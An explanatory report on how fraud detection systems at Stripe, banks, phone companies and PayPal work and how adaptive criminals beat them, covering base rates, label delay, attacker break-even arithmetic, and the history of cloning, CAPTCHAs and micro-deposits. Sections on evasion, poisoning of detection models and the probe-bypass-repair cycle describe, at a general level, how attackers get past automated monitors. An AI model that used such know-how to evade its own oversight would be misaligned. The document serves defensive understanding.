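# Fraud detection against human opponents: how automated defences are beaten, and what that means for automated economic agents

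## How fraud detection works and why its opponents can adapt

Fraud detection is the work of finding payments, accounts and orders that are probably criminal, early enough to stop them or to limit the loss. Banks, card processors, online shops and marketplaces do most of it with software. A fraud detection system scores each payment, account or order for the likelihood of fraud, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The sums are large although the rates are low. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), in a joint report with the European Central Bank, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or a fifth of a basis point. (A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, and the industry often states fraud losses in it.)

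Unlike a weather forecast, a fraud score changes what it predicts, because people whose payments it blocks look for payments it will pass. Anyone who runs an automated economic agent, meaning software that sets prices, buys, sells or pays without a person approving each action, faces the same kind of opponent, and people who work on fraud detection have some thirty years of experience with such opponents.

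### One payment, from checkout to chargeback

Suppose a thief orders a $400 television from an online shop with a stolen card number. Manapat used a similar example in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk he gave to engineers while working at Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses. The processor's software first turns the order into features, which are facts about the payment expressed as numbers or yes-or-no answers. Examples include whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, whether that address belongs to a service that hides where its users are, and how many times a bank has declined the card in the past day. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from 2023, the company's system weighs more than 1,000 such features and reaches a decision in under 100 milliseconds.

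A model combines the features into a score. *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe's documentation for shops, describes scores from 0 to 99. By default, the software blocks payments that score 75 or more, which count as high risk. Payments that score from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk. They go through, but a shop on a suitable plan can queue them for its staff to review. Payments with lower scores simply pass. A threshold is the score at which a system starts to block payments or send them for review, so a shop with a review queue has two.

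The television scores 40 and passes. The request then reaches the bank that issued the card, which runs its own fraud detection system. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe such a system, modelled on the one their industrial partner uses every day. It first checks that the card is active, the account holds enough money and the purchase is within the spending limit. Fast blocking rules then refuse the most blatant frauds. Payments that pass these checks are authorised, but the system keeps examining them. It adds aggregated features that compare the purchase with the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. More rules and a statistical model then score the payment again. As the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains, these later checks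 happen after the first payment has gone through, but in time to block the card against further frauds. Investigators receive the payments with the highest scores and telephone the cardholder. Some recent systems skip the investigator and send the cardholder a text message.

Nobody calls to check the television order, so the shop ships it and the thief sells it. Some weeks later the real cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, which starts a chargeback, a reversal of the card payment. Stripe's *How disputes work* sets out the timetable. Cardholders usually have 120 days from the payment to dispute it. The card network takes the money back from the processor, and the processor takes it from the shop, with a fee. The shop has 7 to 21 days to object, the bank usually has 60 to 75 days to rule, and the whole dispute can take two to three months. The outer limit is often 540 days from the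 transaction, according to Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK*.

The defender uses a chargeback as the label that marks a payment as fraud. Most payments never get an explicit label. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that if no one complains about a payment within a set number of days, the system counts it as honest and adds it to the training data. A fraud that the cardholder overlooks therefore becomes an example of honest behaviour in that data.

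### Rules, supervised models and anomaly detection

Rules are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The bank's rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a realistic example, which sets the fraud score to 0.95 if the previous purchase was made on a different continent less than an hour earlier. An investigator can write such a rule on the day a new fraud appears and delete it when it flags too many honest customers. But a rule covers only a fraud that somebody has already noticed, usually involves only a few features, and reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it.

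Supervised models replace the handwritten rule with a pattern that an algorithm learns from past payments with known labels. Such a model can use many features at once, in combinations that no investigator would think of, but it needs many labels and investigators cannot correct it by hand. Training is difficult because fraud is so rare that a model that called every payment honest would almost always be right. To deal with this, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, and gave each tree all the frauds but only a random selection of the honest payments. In 2022, Stripe moved from a mixed design to a neural network alone, which cut training time by over 85%, to less than two hours. This lets engineers test new ideas several times a day, but it doesn't make the labels arrive any sooner.

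Anomaly detection looks for payments that depart from the normal pattern, without needing labelled examples of fraud. For instance, it can group customers with similar habits and flag the one whose spending suddenly leaves the group. It can pick up a kind of fraud nobody has seen before, a use that *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) notes in some systems. But honest people also do unusual things. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, write that supervised models dominate because unsupervised methods struggle to cover the whole range of legitimate behaviour. O'Reilly's *Fraud Prevention Evaluation and Investment* calls the hybrid of rules and machine learning the most popular arrangement in fraud departments, partly because staff can add a rule when conditions change faster than the model does.

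### Why the defender cannot simply tighten the threshold

The base rate is the share of all transactions that are fraudulent, and it affects how likely a flagged payment is to be fraud. Stripe estimates that about one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, which would mean 1,000 frauds in 1,000,000 payments. If a model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest payments, it catches 900 frauds and produces 9,990 false positives (honest payments flagged as fraud). Of its 10,890 alerts, 8.3% are fraud.

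Now the defender lowers the threshold, so that the system flags more.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds caught | 90% | 95% |
| Share of honest payments flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Frauds caught | 900 | 950 |
| False positives | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Total alerts | 10,890 | 30,920 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 8.3% | 3.1% |

The change stops 50 more frauds and flags 19,980 more honest payments, or about 400 for each additional fraud stopped. If a missed fraud costs $200 on average, the stricter setting saves $10,000, or about 50 cents for each additional honest payment flagged. A shop that loses more than that in profit or goodwill when it inconveniences or turns away an honest customer is better off accepting the 50 frauds.

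In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, then the share of alerts that are fraud is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Real base rates can be lower than the one in the example. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus, by number, were fraudulent in 2024. At that rate, less than 1% of the first model's alerts would be fraud. Data from live systems also show the effect. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that the precision of all their models peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards in their records, and fell in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

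A better model only partly solves this problem. Stripe claims to block only 0.1% of legitimate payments by mistake, a tenth of the rate in the example. Even so, if a model with that error rate caught 90% of frauds, and one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, slightly over half of the payments it blocked would be honest. Staff time is also limited. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, on their partner's advice, that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their larger dataset held more than 54 million payments over ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day.

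### When an attack pays

The attacker has an arithmetic too, and it is simpler. An attempt is worth making while

*p* × *G* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of success, *G* the gain from a success and *c* the cost of an attempt. Manapat's figures allow an estimate. Stolen card numbers sold for $5 to $20, depending on quality, and a thief who resold the goods kept about half their value. With a $10 card and a $400 television that resells for $200, the attack breaks even at a success rate of 5%.

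The model that catches 90% of frauds still leaves the attacker with a large profit. A thousand attempts cost $10,000, and the televisions from the hundred that succeed bring in $20,000. The stricter setting, which catches 95%, reduces the profit to zero but produces those 19,980 extra false positives. If the price of a card then falls to $5, the attack becomes profitable again. Where an attempt costs only ten cents, one success in 2,000 is enough to break even, so a filter has to stop more than 99.95% of attempts before the attacker loses money. Manapat also mentioned that some sellers of stolen cards refund buyers who fail to commit fraud with them, which lowers the attackers' costs because they pay mainly for the successes.

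The rule leaves out the risk of arrest, the work involved and the limited supply of stolen cards, all of which raise *c*. It also treats *p* as fixed, though an attacker can improve it by learning.

### What each side gets to see

An attacker usually learns within seconds whether a payment went through. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a successful payment does not prove that the system found nothing wrong, because the bank may authorise it and still block the card after an investigator reviews the payment. Each stolen card also costs the attacker money and has a different history that affects its score. The attacker cannot see some features, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular terminal. How much these obstacles matter depends mostly on how many cards the attacker can afford to lose.

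The defender's information comes later and has larger gaps. Label delay is the time between a fraud and the defender learning of it. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured it on a working system. The bank had blocked 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Over 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within the first day, so evidence of a changed spending pattern often existed well before the label did. A processor that relies on chargebacks waits longer than a bank that can call its customers. Manapat described leaving the most recent 60 days of payments out of the training data to give disputes time to come in.

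Some labels never arrive, because when a system blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was legitimate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats late labels and missing labels as separate problems. Late labels only make the defender's estimate of performance out of date, provided the delay doesn't depend on the model or on whether the payment was fraudulent. But when the model's own decisions determine which labels exist, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer does not correct it.

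Stripe's remedy was to let some suspected frauds through on purpose. In Manapat's worked example, a system scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud. Because the sample is one in twenty, the whole group above 50 contains an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through unnoticed, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud. Nobody could have calculated that figure without the experiment. A refined version lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. The method costs the company money in fraud losses. Stripe still does something similar. According to its documentation, it alters the score reported to shops on a small subset of payments to measure its models.

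Banks get a quicker but narrower supply of labels from their investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this the alert-feedback interaction. Its weakness is that investigators look only at the payments the model already suspects, and the resulting labels are a skewed sample of the whole. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had proposed keeping the two supplies apart, and the later paper tested the idea on more than 75 million online card payments. One model learned only from about two weeks of investigators' findings. A second learned only from ordinary labels that were at least a week old. The system then averaged the two probabilities:

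*P*(fraud) = ½ *P*(fraud, from feedback) + ½ *P*(fraud, from delayed labels).

The average of the two models picked out fraudulent cards more precisely than a single model trained on both sets of labels together, in which the old labels had outnumbered the fresh ones. The feedback model alone was good at choosing the most suspicious cards but the worst at ranking payments in general, as one would expect from its training data. A standard statistical correction for skewed samples lowered precision, because it gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraud. Delay also hurt detection. A hypothetical system that received correct labels for every payment of the past week did better on every measure than one that had to learn from payments a week older.

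When fraudsters find a new method that works, their payments score low, and investigators do not routinely see low-scoring payments. The fast supply of labels therefore misses the new method almost by definition, and the defender first learns of it from the slow supply. Investigators could check a random selection of low-scoring payments, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues judged this unworkable because each check would replace one on a payment that looks suspicious.

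### Drift that nobody intends, and adaptation

Concept drift is change over time in what fraud or honest behaviour looks like, which makes a trained model less accurate. Much of this drift happens independently of the model, as when people buy more, and different things, during the holidays. Retraining on recent data usually restores accuracy after such changes. Opponents, however, adapt to exploit the model's errors. Correcting one weakness gives them a reason to look for another, so the correction can itself cause more drift.

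A fall in accuracy does not show whether shoppers or thieves have changed their behaviour. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payment data from non-adjacent months, so that behaviour changed abruptly. The precision of a model trained only on delayed labels fell by 12.5%, and that of their combined model by 7.7%. This is good evidence that fresh labels help, but it is not known how much of the change between months came from shoppers and how much from thieves. The two kinds of change also interact. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud scenarios* notes that fraudsters benefit from shifts in the volume and character of genuine payments.

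Manapat warned against assuming too quickly that an opponent is responsible when fraud detection gets worse. A year after its first model, Stripe trained another with the same features and method, and it performed much worse. The first model had spent the year blocking payments, so the second model's training data did not show whether those payments would have turned out to be fraudulent. Manapat accepted that fraudsters adapt, but said this did not explain so large a drop.

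### Evasion, poisoning, displacement and the adaptation cycle

Evasion, one of several ways an opponent can adapt, means making a fraudulent transaction look more like an honest one so that a deployed model passes it. The model itself does not change. Lunghi and colleagues regard evasion as the main danger in card fraud, but they stress how little anyone had measured it, and they found only a few studies that had tried it on fraud detection systems.

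Poisoning means feeding a model misleading examples so that it later lets fraud through. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that card thieves can do much of it, because even a large group working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect a model that trains on a bank's entire traffic. But they say poisoning is somewhat easier when a system gives recent data extra weight to keep up with ordinary drift, because the attacker's recent transactions then get extra weight too.

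Displacement is the movement of fraud from a secured channel to an unsecured one. Fraudsters can do this without defeating the detection model. The EBA reported that strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of the payer's identity, remains effective against the types of fraud it was meant to prevent, while fraud by manipulating the payer is rising. A defender who counts only the fraud in the secured channel will see it fall whether the fraudsters have given up or moved elsewhere.

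Evasion tends to run in a cycle. Attackers begin by probing, making cheap attempts to find out what passes. Card testing is a common form of this. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes criminals making payments of a couple of dollars or less to see whether a stolen card works before they try larger sums. Attackers have a bypass once some combination gets through reliably, and it spreads as the discoverer repeats it, sells it or is copied. The defender detects the bypass when chargebacks accumulate or an investigator spots the pattern, then repairs the system by writing a rule, adding a feature or retraining the model. The attackers then recalculate whether the fraud is still profitable, and they probe the repaired system, move to another channel or stop.

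The longer a bypass takes to repair, the more it is worth to the attackers. In the earlier example, the card costs $10 and the television resells for $200. If a bypass raises the success rate from 10% to 60%, the average profit per attempt rises from $10 to $110. At 100 attempts a day, the attackers make $11,000 if the repair takes one day and $110,000 if it takes ten.

Repairs to a fraud detector can greatly improve it. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* reports a claim by Stripe's head of applied machine learning that a new model raised detection of card testing on the company's largest users from 59% to 97%, with no rise in wrongly declined payments. Stripe also says that such attacks on its network have fallen by 80%. These are the company's own figures, and WhiteSight adds that card testing is rising across the industry. Some attackers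 may have moved to other processors, which Stripe's figures would not show.

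## 1990 to 2003: phone cloning, card scoring and PayPal

In the early 1990s, Mellon Bank looked for credit card fraud with rules that treated every customer alike. One rule flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, though an honest customer could easily make that many on holiday. These rules flagged up to 1,000 transactions a day, according to American Banker's late 1993 article *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. Investigators narrowed the list, telephoned about 150 cardholders a day and found one fraud a week.

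### Neural networks for card fraud

Mellon replaced the rules with a neural network from Nestor, a company in Providence, Rhode Island. A neural network combines its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the output matches examples with known answers. Nestor's network was trained on ordinary account activity and past frauds, and it gave each account a risk score. Seven months after installation, the system flagged about 400 of 1.6 million accounts a day. Investigators made about 120 calls a day and found four frauds.

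One call in 30 now uncovered a fraud, compared with roughly one in 1,000 before. Because fraud was rare, about 99 of every 100 flagged accounts still turned out to be honest. The bank also cut the time that a blocked account waited for an investigator from 11 days to two. It expected its fraud losses for 1993 to fall by 40%.

Ghosh and Reilly described the Mellon work in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994). They trained the network on a large sample of labelled transactions, including frauds involving lost and stolen cards, counterfeits, false applications, mail orders and cards that never reached the customer. They tested it on all account activity over the following two months. They reported that it found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. Testing on a later period is stricter than testing on a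 random sample from the training period, because the model cannot learn from frauds that have not happened yet. But the thieves in the test data had faced only the old rules, so the test could not show how well the network would do once thieves adapted to it.

HNC, a San Diego company, sold a competing system, Falcon, which scored each account with two models. The first was trained on fraud data from all HNC's clients, so it could help a bank detect kinds of fraud that had so far hit only other banks. The second modelled each cardholder's habits, because five transactions in a day might be normal for some people. By late 1993 Falcon covered close to 25 million accounts for nine major clients, and HNC expected that number to almost triple in 1994. Clients paid between $250,000 and $2 million. One client, Colonial National Bank, said it had cut losses from counterfeit and undelivered cards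 by as much as 50%.

These results come from companies that sold the systems or had just bought them. Reilly was a vice president at Nestor. The banks compared their losses before and after installation, without a control group, and Mellon's figures covered only seven months. HNC's chief executive told American Banker that Falcon's technology had originally detected tanks hidden among boulders and trees. Fraud is similarly rare, but the tank comparison leaves out how thieves adapt.

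### Cloned phones

Mobile phone companies had a similar problem. An analogue phone identified itself to the network by broadcasting two numbers, one for the customer's line and one for the handset. The network checked only that the pair belonged to a valid account. Because phones sent the numbers unencrypted, criminals could intercept them and program them into another phone, known as a clone. The network then billed the clone's calls to the real customer.

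Customers who noticed the calls did not have to pay for them. The phone companies absorbed the losses, including connection and long-distance charges owed to others, according to *Cellular Telephone Cloning*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000). The industry's trade association, the CTIA, put the average loss at $760 for each stolen pair of numbers between 1996 and 1998. Cloning also appealed to drug dealers and other criminals because nobody could trace the calls to them.

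The companies first asked customers to enter a PIN before each call. But the phones broadcast the PIN unencrypted too, so criminals with better equipment could intercept it. Other checks looked for impossible patterns in the call records. A collision check raised an alarm when two calls on one account overlapped. A velocity check raised one when a customer seemed to have travelled too fast, for example by calling from New York and then from Los Angeles 20 minutes later. Both checks worked only if the real customer used the phone at about the same time as the criminal, and many people hardly used their mobile phones.

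### How Fawcett and Provost built an adaptive detector

In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) tried to detect clones from changes in how each customer used the phone. They worked at NYNEX Science and Technology, part of a telephone company, and had four months of call records from the New York City area. Each record contained 31 facts about a call, such as its length, origin and destination.

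Fawcett and Provost compared each customer's calls with that customer's own past, because a call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there and strange for someone from Boston. They judged a whole day of calls at a time, because even one customer's calls vary so much that any model trained to classify single calls as honest or fraudulent produced too many false positives if it caught a useful share of the cloned accounts. Their system, DC-1, did this in three steps.

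**Learning rules.** Fawcett and Provost's program examined 879 cloned accounts, one at a time, and looked for differences between the customer's calls and the criminal's. On one account it might learn that a call made at night from the Bronx had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. Fawcett and Provost use an imaginary case to explain why the program had to treat accounts separately. Half of all customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and criminals always use the clones in the other city. If the program pooled all the calls, neither city would look suspicious, but within each account the change of city would be obvious. The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and a selection step reduced these to 99 that together covered the accounts.

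**Profiling customers.** A rule about night calls from the Bronx is useless for a customer who lives there. DC-1 therefore turned each rule into two monitors, which measured how far a customer's behaviour departed from normal. It first observed each account for 30 days without fraud. One kind of monitor recorded the highest number of matching calls in a day, and signalled when a later day exceeded it. The other kind recorded the average airtime of matching calls, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the airtime usually varies from day to day. If the airtime on a later day, *A*, was above average, the monitor's output was

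(*A* − μ) / σ.

If a customer averages five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes of calls from there gets a value of (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. The same 15 minutes would get a lower value for a customer with the same average whose calling varied more from night to night.

**Combining the evidence.** The 99 rules produced 198 monitors, many of which overlapped or did not help. A selection procedure kept 11. DC-1 then learned a weight *w* for the output *m* of each monitor, and raised an alarm when

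*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*m*₁₁ ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. It chose the threshold that cost the company least on the training data. Fawcett and Provost estimated that a false positive cost $5 of an analyst's time, and that missed fraud cost 40 cents for each minute of calls.

They ran the test ten times with different accounts, each time on 5,000 days of account activity, 20% of which contained fraud. For comparison, they built a detector from 13 handmade methods that represented the best existing practice they knew of.

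| Method | Best accuracy | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Collision and velocity checks | 82% | $17,578 |
| Sudden increases in use | 88% | $6,938 |
| Best single DC-1 monitor | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen handmade methods | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the handmade methods | 92% | $5,078 |

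DC-1 reduced costs by 18% compared with the handmade methods. The collision and velocity checks saved almost nothing, although the industry considered them reliable. Their alarms were nearly always right, but they missed many days of fraud because the calls neither overlapped nor implied impossible travel.

A simple check for sudden increases in use achieved most of the possible saving. The 13 handmade methods together cost only $381 less, a difference smaller than the normal variation between test runs. Fawcett and Provost warn that this comparison overrates the simple check, because its false positives fall on the heaviest users. These are the customers a phone company has most reason not to annoy, so each false positive probably costs more than the $5 assumed.

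The labels were also less reliable than they looked, because customers and staff usually agreed on a range of dates for the fraud, and the company refunded the calls in that range without asking about each one. When the rule-learning program first ran, it found values that seemed to identify fraud very reliably, such as a cell site numbered zero. But the refund process sometimes erased or replaced parts of the record, so the program had learned to recognise refunds. Fawcett and Provost removed the records with these values and started again.

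### Why they made adaptation the aim

The 13 handmade methods had taken several person-months to build, whereas DC-1 could produce a new detector in a few hours of computing time. Fawcett and Provost considered this speed as important as the saving, because criminals constantly changed how they used cloned phones in response to new detection methods. By the time staff had tuned a system by hand, the pattern it was meant to detect might have disappeared. The amount of fraud and the cost of each kind of mistake also changed from month to month.

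They tested only the part of this claim about adjusting to the volume of fraud. They took a detector trained on data with 20% fraud and ran it on data where the share ranged from 1% to 25%. A second detector, which readjusted its threshold for each level of fraud, consistently cost less, and its advantage was largest where the level differed most from the training data. The experiment did not include criminals who changed their methods to avoid DC-1, because the records dated from before it was used.

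Fawcett and Provost also expected that a system that adapted quickly would discourage fraud, because criminals would leave it alone "in favor of easier prey". That would protect the company that owned the system but displace the fraud onto other companies' customers.

### What ended analogue cloning

Fawcett and Provost reported predictions that authentication would eventually end cloning, which they did not expect detection to do. A phone with authentication holds a secret code. When it places a call, it proves that it has the secret by exchanging other codes with the network. The secret is never sent over the air, as Urgent Communications explained. Someone who intercepts the exchange therefore cannot use it to build a working clone, even if they could imitate the customer's calling habits.

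Authentication needed new equipment in both phones and networks. The trade publication RCR Wireless noted that handsets made since January 1996 had to support it, but that replacing the older ones would take several years. Fawcett and Provost estimated that about 30 million American phones could not use it. Companies could protect these phones with radio fingerprinting, which recognises a phone by small peculiarities in its signal. They could also use call records to detect fraud on any phone, but only after the criminal had made some calls.

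Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile, whose fraud department had advised Fawcett and Provost, was among the first companies to switch. It announced that its fraud had fallen by 70% since it introduced authentication in May 1996 and began to roll out radio fingerprinting (Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile, 1997). Fraud fell by 74% in its own area but by only 57% among customers using other companies' networks, which often lacked the new checks. The company described detection software as its second line of defence, useful for alerting customers and shutting down clones quickly. It also reported more than 390 arrests in a year, so the new technology may not account for the whole fall in fraud.

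National losses fell too. Gregson (1999), in *IS WIRELESS FRAUD ON THE DECLINE?*, reported the CTIA's estimate that fraud losses dropped from more than $800 million in 1996, or 4% of industry revenue, to around $150 million in 1998, or less than 0.5%. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, concluded that technical measures had virtually eliminated cloning by the end of the decade. They also found little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud. Kemper was a director at the CTIA, which had an interest in that conclusion.

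Some people in the industry were less confident. Gregson quoted a fraud specialist who compared the contest to table tennis, with the ball going back and forth. Subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account with a false identity or no intention of paying, made up half the losses in 1998, and the CTIA expected it to overtake cloning in 1999. Companies often recorded subscription fraud as ordinary bad debt because they couldn't tell a fraudster from a customer who had failed to pay. Call prices were also falling, so the same amount of fraud appeared as a smaller loss.

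Still, displacement on this scale would have replaced only a small part of the cloning losses. If the 1998 losses were split evenly, subscription fraud cost about $75 million that year. If there was none in 1996, it rose by that amount while cloning losses fell by about $725 million, roughly ten times as much. Subscription fraud could have replaced a larger share if companies hid a lot of it in their bad debts, but the hidden amount would have to be very large to cancel the improvement.

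Nobody seems to have measured how much detection contributed. According to RCR Wireless, the CTIA credited an "arsenal of containment tools" rather than any single measure. Detection was probably most useful in the years when millions of phones could not authenticate themselves, and on networks that had not installed the new checks. Some small companies never installed them. A CTIA vice president asked Gregson why anyone would buy $10,000 of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem. Going without the checks made sense for a small company, but it gave criminals somewhere to use clones of other companies' phones.

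### PayPal in the summer of 2000

Confinity, which Max Levchin and Peter Thiel had founded, merged with Elon Musk's X.com in early 2000 to form the company that became PayPal. Both were Silicon Valley companies that let people send money by email, mainly to pay for things they had bought on the auction site eBay. Anyone with a web browser and a card number could open an account, so PayPal, unlike a phone company, could not protect itself by replacing its customers' equipment.

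Levchin, who was in charge of technology, said in a talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Coping with Fraud*, 2004) that people had warned the founders about chargebacks, but neither he nor Thiel knew what they were. Six months after the launch there had been none, so they concluded that people were basically honest. Levchin later learned that the first chargebacks usually arrive after about six and a half months. By June 2000, he said, the company was losing something like $12 million a month to fraud.

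Sequoia's *PayPal*, a podcast episode the venture capital firm made about two decades later, puts the losses at over $10 million a month. Roelof Botha, who had joined PayPal that spring, says in the episode that most of the money went to people with stolen card numbers. They charged a few hundred dollars to a card, moved the money through other PayPal accounts and withdrew it. This was so dangerous because they wrote programs to open the accounts, so one person could run thousands. Programs also opened accounts just to collect the bonus that PayPal paid to new customers. At the same time, investors had almost stopped funding internet companies, and Levchin expected PayPal to run out of money within a few months.

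The exact losses are uncertain. BigDATAwire's *PayPal Feeds the DL Beast with Huge Vault of Fraud Data* (2019) cites *The PayPal Wars*, a book about the company, for losses of $2,300 an hour, which is only about $1.7 million a month, and 1.2% of payments. If both figures describe the same period, PayPal was handling around $140 million of payments a month, and a loss of $12 million would have been almost 9% of that. Levchin remembered the highest rate only as "well above 1%". The gap is too large to be explained by rounding, but the accounts may describe different months or count different things.

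### The fraudster who wrote to Levchin

One of the people opening false accounts found Levchin's email address and began sending him reports on how each new defence had failed. Levchin remembers getting about half a dozen a week from this man, who was somewhere in Eastern Europe and whom the podcast calls Igor. Once, PayPal's engineers renamed the fields in the sign-up form to disrupt the automatic programs. Igor replied that his programs still worked and that he had created 20,000 accounts that day.

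The emails showed PayPal that the change had failed, which is information fraud departments rarely have. Chargebacks would have taken months to show the same thing. Levchin, who was born in Ukraine and could write to the fraudsters in their own language, also visited the online forums where they discussed PayPal.

To stop Igor, Levchin wanted new customers to solve a puzzle that was too hard for a program but easy enough not to drive them away. Late one Friday night, an engineer, David Gausebeck, suggested reading distorted text, which he remembered from university as a standard problem in computer vision. Levchin bought every text-recognition program he could find in a local electronics shop and checked that none could read the distorted text. They had the test working on the site within a few days, and it stopped Igor.

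The number of new accounts immediately fell by half. Levchin took this as a sign that the test worked, because PayPal already believed that half of new accounts were fraudulent. Some honest customers may also have given up, and the podcast doesn't count them separately. But Gausebeck recalls that the easy, high-volume attacks stopped at once, and Igor's next email was an insult.

The Gausebeck-Levchin test was one of the first of what were later called CAPTCHAs, tests for telling people from computers. According to the podcast, it was the first in commercial use. Gausebeck expected it to start a new arms race, and people later found ways to get past CAPTCHAs cheaply and in bulk.

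A second lasting invention checked that a customer had access to a bank account. Sanjay Bhargava, who had come from X.com, suggested that PayPal make two small deposits into the account a customer wanted to use. A customer who received 12 cents and 35 cents would type 1235 into the website. Only someone who could see the account's transactions would know the code, and a guess had about one chance in 10,000 of being right. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers now also needed access to a real bank account.

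Both inventions raised the cost of each attempt, which section 1 called *c*. Like phone authentication, neither needed labels, because neither depended on telling an honest payment from a fraudulent one. Levchin says that he and his colleagues at PayPal also came up with and built "hundreds and hundreds" of ideas that didn't work. People remember the test and the deposits because they succeeded, but leaving out the failures would make such fixes seem easier for a defender to find than they are.

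### How far the fraud rate fell

Levchin has given several figures for PayPal's fraud rate.

| Fraud rate | When, according to Levchin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 1% | At its worst | Stanford talk, 2004 |
| 0.55% | End of 2001 | Stanford talk, 2004 |
| 0.49% | Middle of 2001 | Stanford talk, 2004 |
| 0.37% | End of 2001 | Stanford talk, 2004 |
| 0.27% | Early 2004 | Stanford talk, 2004 |
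| 0.19% | When he left PayPal | Sequoia podcast |

The talk gives two different rates for the end of 2001, and the first was probably meant for the end of 2000. The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Levchin left within months of eBay's purchase of PayPal, which closed in October 2002, so the rate of 0.19% should come before the 0.27% that he described in 2004 as still falling. The figures may differ because the talk measured fraud as a share of the money PayPal handled, while in the podcast he spoke of a share of transactions, or he may have misremembered.

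All the figures nevertheless show a large fall. Levchin said that online businesses lost about 1% on average at the time, and he thought 0.19% was the theoretical minimum. BigDATAwire reported outside estimates of about 0.32% in 2019, when PayPal was a much larger business with far better models.

### Thiel's argument for combining people and machines

In *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, Thiel concluded from these events that computers and people are good at different things, and that businesses gain most by combining them. PayPal's engineers first wrote software that identified and cancelled fraudulent payments automatically. After an hour or two, the thieves would notice and change their methods, and the software could not respond. Human analysts were harder to fool, so the engineers built a tool, named Igor after the fraudster, that picked out the most suspicious transactions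 and displayed them clearly to analysts, who made the final decision.

This argument is partly convincing. If thieves can change their methods in an hour or two, a model that learns from chargebacks will always be months behind, whereas an analyst can notice that dozens of new accounts are sending money to the same place and act before any cardholder complains. Many people continued to work on fraud at PayPal long afterwards, and BigDATAwire still described them as an important part of the company's defences in 2019.

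But Mellon already divided the work this way in 1993. The computer flagged accounts and investigators decided which cardholders to call, both before and after the neural network arrived. The 28-fold increase in discoveries came from a better model. Human review had helped little under the old rules because almost all the accounts they flagged belonged to honest customers.

Two of PayPal's defences, the Gausebeck-Levchin test and the two deposits, were important exceptions because they worked without an analyst. The test stopped Igor, who had beaten the earlier automatic defences. He could see exactly what it required, but he could not quickly write a program that read the distorted text. When PayPal merely renamed the fields in its form, he needed only a small change to his program. How hard a defence was to get around seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a computer applied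 it.

Thiel's account also leaves out the possibility that software could adapt without an analyst choosing the rules. DC-1 had already shown in 1997 that a program could rebuild a detector in hours. It needed fresh labels from customers and staff, so people would still have been involved, but they would have supplied examples of fraud instead of judging every suspicious payment. In his Stanford talk, Levchin described PayPal's defences mainly as a numerical system that could tell almost instantly whether money was stolen. He declined to explain the individual tools because they were secret and still in use. Because of this secrecy, and because PayPal introduced analysts, models and barriers to opening accounts within a short period, it is difficult to know how much each contributed to the fall in fraud.

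Having a person review a very small payment can also cost more than the payment itself, and this problem became more important when software began to buy things.

### What happened to PayPal's competitors

The people who tell this story were on the winning side. Levchin said at Stanford that PayPal had a "perverse symbiotic relationship" with the Russian criminals who caused most of its losses. As PayPal improved its defences, the criminals developed better ways to steal and also used them on PayPal's competitors, which Levchin claimed wiped the competitors out. When PayPal began to charge fees in the autumn of 2000, some customers left in protest, but they came back because they could not find another company to take their payments.

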